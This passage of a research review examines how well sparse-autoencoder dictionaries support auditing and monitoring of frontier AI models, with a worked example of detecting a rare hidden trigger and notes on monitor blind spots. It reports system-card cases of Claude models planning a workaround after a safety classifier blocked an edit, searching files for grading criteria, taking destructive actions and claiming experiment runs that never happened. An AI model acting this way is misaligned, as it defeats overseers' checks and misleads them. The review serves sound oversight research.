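The theory would have predicted the direction of some results moderately well. It predicts little superposition for an easy forecasting task and more overlap in narrow image networks, but it fails for the four shapes. For Chronos, GraphCast and the cell models, someone could have explained almost any outcome afterwards by choosing a suitable number of features.

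### How success criteria shape the pattern

Different definitions of success could by themselves explain why dictionaries seem to work almost everywhere except in small forecasting models. At the last encoder layer of Chronos, Mishra counts all 200 latents as important because the error rose in every test. By Yıldırım's standard, the same layer would count as a negative result, because removing all 200 together hardly changed the error.

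Some methods also train for part of what their evaluations measure. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries of 1,280 latents on models that predict outcomes in intensive care from 132 to 135 variables. Four clinicians rated the resulting concepts plausible, with average scores of 4.07 to 4.40. But the training objective rewards latents for using variables from a single system of the body, such as the heart or kidneys. A concept made of related variables is likely to look plausible to a doctor even if the model doesn't use it.

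Publication bias probably adds to the imbalance. Researchers can present only their few best latents out of thousands, but they have little to publish if they recognise nothing in the dictionary. Yıldırım's negative result had an obvious audience because it helps explain why simple linear models forecast so well, but failures without such a use may never be published.

A fairer comparison would use the same tests in every domain. Researchers would fix a list of concepts in advance and report, for each one, scores for the best latent, the best neuron and a supervised probe on the whole activation vector. They would then repeat the tests on an untrained network. The GraphCast study comes closest, with labelled events, neurons from the same model and an untrained control, but it lacks a supervised probe on all 512 neurons. Such a probe would show whether GraphCast represents blocking events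 that its dictionaries missed.

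## What this means for auditing frontier models

Auditors examine frontier models, the most capable of their time, for hidden goals and unsafe behaviour. They could use a dictionary to find features that nobody thought to look for, to monitor a concept chosen in advance, such as deception, or to support a claim that something is absent, such as a hidden goal. Each use requires a different forecast of what the dictionary will recover.

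### What each use requires

A dictionary can turn up something unexpected even if it has latents for only some of the features that matter. False leads waste time, but the auditor can test each lead by changing the latent and observing what the model does. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by strength. A probe can support one of the weakest claims, that the activations contain the feature. The strongest claims, which explain how the network produces its output, need an intervention that changes behaviour.

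Monitoring a named concept is more demanding, because the auditor needs to know how often the latent fires when the concept is present and when it is absent, in the kind of text the monitor will process. Absorption can cause a latent to miss cases even if it looks good in the examples that activate it most strongly. A latent for deception, for instance, might not fire on lies about test results because a more specific latent fires instead. The auditor can measure both rates with labelled examples, but could also use the same examples to train a probe.

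A claim of absence depends on how likely the audit was to find the feature if it existed. Let $\pi$ be the auditor's initial probability that the model has the feature, and $d$ the chance that the audit finds it if so. If the audit finds nothing, the probability becomes

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d} .$$

If a model has a 10% probability of having a problem before an audit, and an audit with a 90% chance of detecting that problem finds nothing, the probability falls to 1.1%. With a 5% chance of detection, it falls only to 9.5%, so the audit provides almost no reassurance.

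### A worked example

Suppose a model writes weaker code whenever a prompt mentions a certain small company, and the auditor doesn't know this. Assume the following:

- The company comes up once in 50 million tokens of the dictionary's training data.
- The dictionary trained on 10 billion tokens.
- It has 12 million live latents, like the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.
- The auditor runs 20 million tokens of similar text through the model and checks which latents fire.

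The company comes up about 200 times while the dictionary trains. But under the rule that fitted Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept needs to appear about once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of getting its own latent, and this company appears only about once in 50 million. Templeton and colleagues found that the chance follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of frequency. The steepness of that curve is another assumption. The company's chance of getting a latent is 19% if the odds are proportional to frequency (12 to 50), and 5% if they are proportional to the square of frequency.

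The company must also be mentioned in the audit. The expected number of mentions in 20 million tokens is 0.4, so the chance of at least one is 33%. Multiplying the two chances gives only 2 to 6%. The table shows how this changes with the data.

| Change to the assumptions | Mentions while the dictionary trains | Chance of a dedicated latent | Chance that it exists and fires in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
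| None | 200 | 5–19% | 2–6% |
| 100 times as many mentions in the audit text | 200 | 5–19% | 5–19% |
| No mentions in the audit text | 200 | 5–19% | 0% |
| 100 times as many mentions in the dictionary's training data | 20,000 | 96% or more | 32–33% |
| 100 times as many mentions in both | 20,000 | 96% or more | 96% or more |
| No mentions in the dictionary's training data | 0 | About 0% | About 0% |

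A better dictionary doesn't help if the audit text lacks the triggering context. An audit based on ordinary chats could easily miss a behaviour that occurs only when the model works as an agent on a company's code. The auditor could instead browse the examples that activated each latent during the dictionary's training, but there are 12 million latents to search, and one that fires on a company's name looks harmless. Someone would still have to test the code the model writes with and without the name to discover the problem.

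The last column therefore gives upper limits on the chance of finding the behaviour through a dedicated latent. An auditor might start with a 10% probability that the model has the behaviour. With 100 times as many mentions in both datasets, finding nothing would lower that probability to 0.4% or less if the auditor always recognises the latent's importance, but only to about 9% if the auditor recognises it one time in ten.

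Solving this with a larger dictionary would take much more compute. The dictionary would need about 50 million live latents to have an even chance of including one for the feature. Templeton and colleagues reason that if a dictionary must be trained on a fixed number of examples of each feature, its training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Here that means about 42 billion tokens. Since training compute scales with the number of latents times the number of training steps, the total would be about 17 times as high.

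Adding relevant text to the dictionary's training data takes far fewer resources, but the auditor has to guess which text is relevant. It may also help less than the table suggests, because extra examples for the dictionary can't make the model represent a concept it never learned.

Feed-forward neurons offer a partial check. They need no separate training, and Arora and colleagues found that they are as sparse a basis as latents. But the audit text still has to activate them, and a rare feature may correspond to a combination of neurons.

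### The hidden-objective experiment

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested auditing methods on a language model they had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this hidden objective, and three found it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose odd behaviour, and searches of the training data.

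The experiment shows that dictionaries can contribute to a successful audit, but not how much they contributed. The three successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. To separate the dictionary's effect from that of the training data, the experiment would have needed teams that had everything except the dictionary.

The objective may also have been unusually easy to find, because Marks and colleagues had trained the model on many documents describing the flaws, which made the relevant concepts common in its training data. This case is closer to the rows in the worked example with 100 times as many mentions than to the first row. A goal that arose by accident might involve concepts that appear far less often in training.

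### Comparisons with probes and prompting

Dictionaries have done worse when the auditor already knows what to look for. In AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, simple supervised directions detected concepts better than dictionary latents did. One such direction is the difference between the average activation vectors with and without a concept.

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions that might favour dictionaries, including scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change in the data between training and testing. Classifiers based on latents outperformed standard methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods did not consistently improve results.

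In the same year, a team at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes worked very well, even on kinds of request absent from their training data. Classifiers based on a few dictionary latents did worse, and training the dictionary on chat data closed about half the gap. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Barin Pacela and colleagues reply that such failures aren't evidence against superposition. They add that dictionaries seem less brittle in specialised domains such as medical questions and pathology. But in their synthetic tests, both dictionaries and linear probes did poorly on new combinations of features. Auditors should therefore test either method on text unlike its training data before relying on it.

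All of these comparisons use concepts that someone had named and labelled, so they are a fair test of monitoring, and an auditor who has good labels should start with a probe. They don't test discovery, because nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of.

### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used dictionaries to monitor Claude Mythos Preview during the later stages of its training, according to the system card it published with the model in April 2026. Researchers picked latents for a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour and awareness of being evaluated. They regularly sampled transcripts of the model's work, recorded each latent's highest activation and flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.

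Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The researchers dropped groups in which a latent fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about deception rather than deceiving anyone. They reviewed the most concerning of the rest by hand. In one transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored, and the model eventually found the grading criteria.

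The 1% threshold limits false alarms for each latent, but they accumulate across latents. If 50 unrelated latents each flag 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 40% of those transcripts get at least one flag, so the later filtering is essential. We also can't tell from the threshold how many concerning transcripts the latents missed. To estimate that, reviewers would have to read a random sample of the transcripts that no latent flagged.

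Anthropic also used latents to investigate why the model sometimes took overly aggressive actions. In one session, a safety classifier blocked an edit and the model planned a workaround. Latents related to secrecy and policy violations fired, although neither was mentioned in the text. The dictionary provided a hypothesis that someone reading the transcript might have missed.

A second tool changed the interpretation. An activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe activation vectors in words, indicated that the audited model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the model getting around a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong. An auditor with only the latents' labels could have reported a guilty intention that the other evidence didn't support.

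Interventions were also harder to interpret than the latents' labels suggest. Amplifying latents for transgressive actions made such actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, because greater awareness of a transgression can make the model cautious or lead it to refuse. A successful intervention is therefore good evidence that the model uses a direction, but it may not show whether suppressing it would make the model safer.

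The most reliable effects came from vectors for emotions and personality traits, which researchers built by contrasting examples of named concepts. Adding vectors for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Anthropic found this somewhat unexpected, so supervised methods can also reveal surprising effects if someone thinks to test the concept.

### From latents to written descriptions

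In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model knows some of its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive while it takes them. The workaround case is a reason to be cautious about such statements, because an internal signal that an action breaks a rule is different from a belief that the action is wrong.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies on another method, the natural language autoencoder, in its section on the model's internals. This method uses two language models. One turns an activation vector into text, and the other estimates the vector from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, as it does for a sparse autoencoder, but the intermediate code is a written description instead of a list of latents.

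A Claude-based investigator used these descriptions to look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote or went beyond what its behaviour showed. In one session, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and claimed that the second version had won "in my runs", though it had no way to run the game. The descriptions of its activations at that point included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

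Written descriptions can express concepts that have no dedicated latent, so the frequency rule for dictionaries doesn't apply to them directly. But accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is true, and Anthropic had warned in April that activation verbalisers can make up details. The investigator worked on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. The method can help explain a behaviour that someone has noticed, but here it wasn't used to search for unnoticed behaviours.

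The change of method doesn't mean Anthropic has abandoned dictionaries. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) from June includes new work on sparse autoencoders that average over turns of a conversation. The company's assessments also still include white-box analysis, meaning analysis of a model's internals. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card for the next models, Mowshowitz (2026) lists a section on white-box analysis.

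### Can a dictionary support a claim of absence?

Developers do claim that their models are free of certain problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular processes used to train these models, and the alignment assessment. Combining several kinds of evidence is sensible because no single search of a model's internals is known to have a high chance of detecting a problem.

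In the September card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Behavioural evidence therefore changed the company's overall judgement.

People who defend dictionaries as a source of hypotheses and people who reject them as a basis for assurance can both be right. The secrecy latents in Mythos Preview were useful even if the dictionary missed thousands of other features. But auditors can't conclude that a feature is absent from a model just because the dictionary doesn't contain it. High benchmark scores don't justify that conclusion either, since dictionaries with nearly random directions score almost as well as trained ones on several common tests.

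The best way to strengthen a claim that a model has no hidden behaviour is to measure the chance of detecting one. Researchers could train a set of models with different hidden behaviours, some triggered only in rare contexts, and ask auditors to find them. If auditors found 15 out of 20, the estimated chance of detection would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. Repeating the test without the dictionary would show how much the dictionary helps. The test would still overestimate the chance of detection if planted behaviours are easier to find than those that arise by accident.

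### What an audit report should disclose

Readers of an audit can't judge a finding of "nothing suspicious" without knowing where and how the auditor looked. The table lists the minimum that an audit using a dictionary should report.

| Item | What to disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Site and model version | Layer, part of the layer, and training snapshot | Features can differ between sites and change during training |
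| Size | Width $m$, dictionary size $M$, live latents, and the sample used to count them | The frequency rule uses live latents |
| Fit | L0 and the share of variance left unexplained | The wrong L0 can mix features, and the unexplained part may contain missed ones |
| Dictionary training data | Number of tokens, sources, and contexts left out | Concepts absent from the data are unlikely to get latents |
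| Audit data | Number of tokens, kinds of task, and contexts left out | A latent can't fire if its context never comes up |
| Search | Number of latents examined and how the auditor chose them | Some will match a topic by chance |
| Controls | Results for random directions, an untrained network, single neurons, probes and repeated training runs | Each control rules out some artefacts |
| Interventions | Effects on behaviour, including cases with no effect or the opposite effect | A label alone doesn't show what the model uses |
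| Expected blind spots | Estimated chance of detection for rare concepts and untested contexts | A claim of absence depends on it |

Published accounts differ in how much of this they include. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues gave the three dictionary sizes and the share of dead latents in each. They also reported that fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token and that the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The Mythos Preview method description gives the site, about two thirds of the way through the model, and the stage of training. It omits the dictionary size and L0, so readers can't estimate which concepts were too rare to have a latent. A developer that keeps such figures private for commercial reasons could still give them to an outside auditor.

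The statement about blind spots should be specific enough to check. For the dictionary in the worked example, the auditor could write that single-word concepts rarer than about once in 12 million training tokens probably have no latent of their own. The auditor would add that the audit text contained no agentic coding sessions, and that there was at most about a 6% chance of seeing a dedicated latent fire for a trigger as rare as the company's name.
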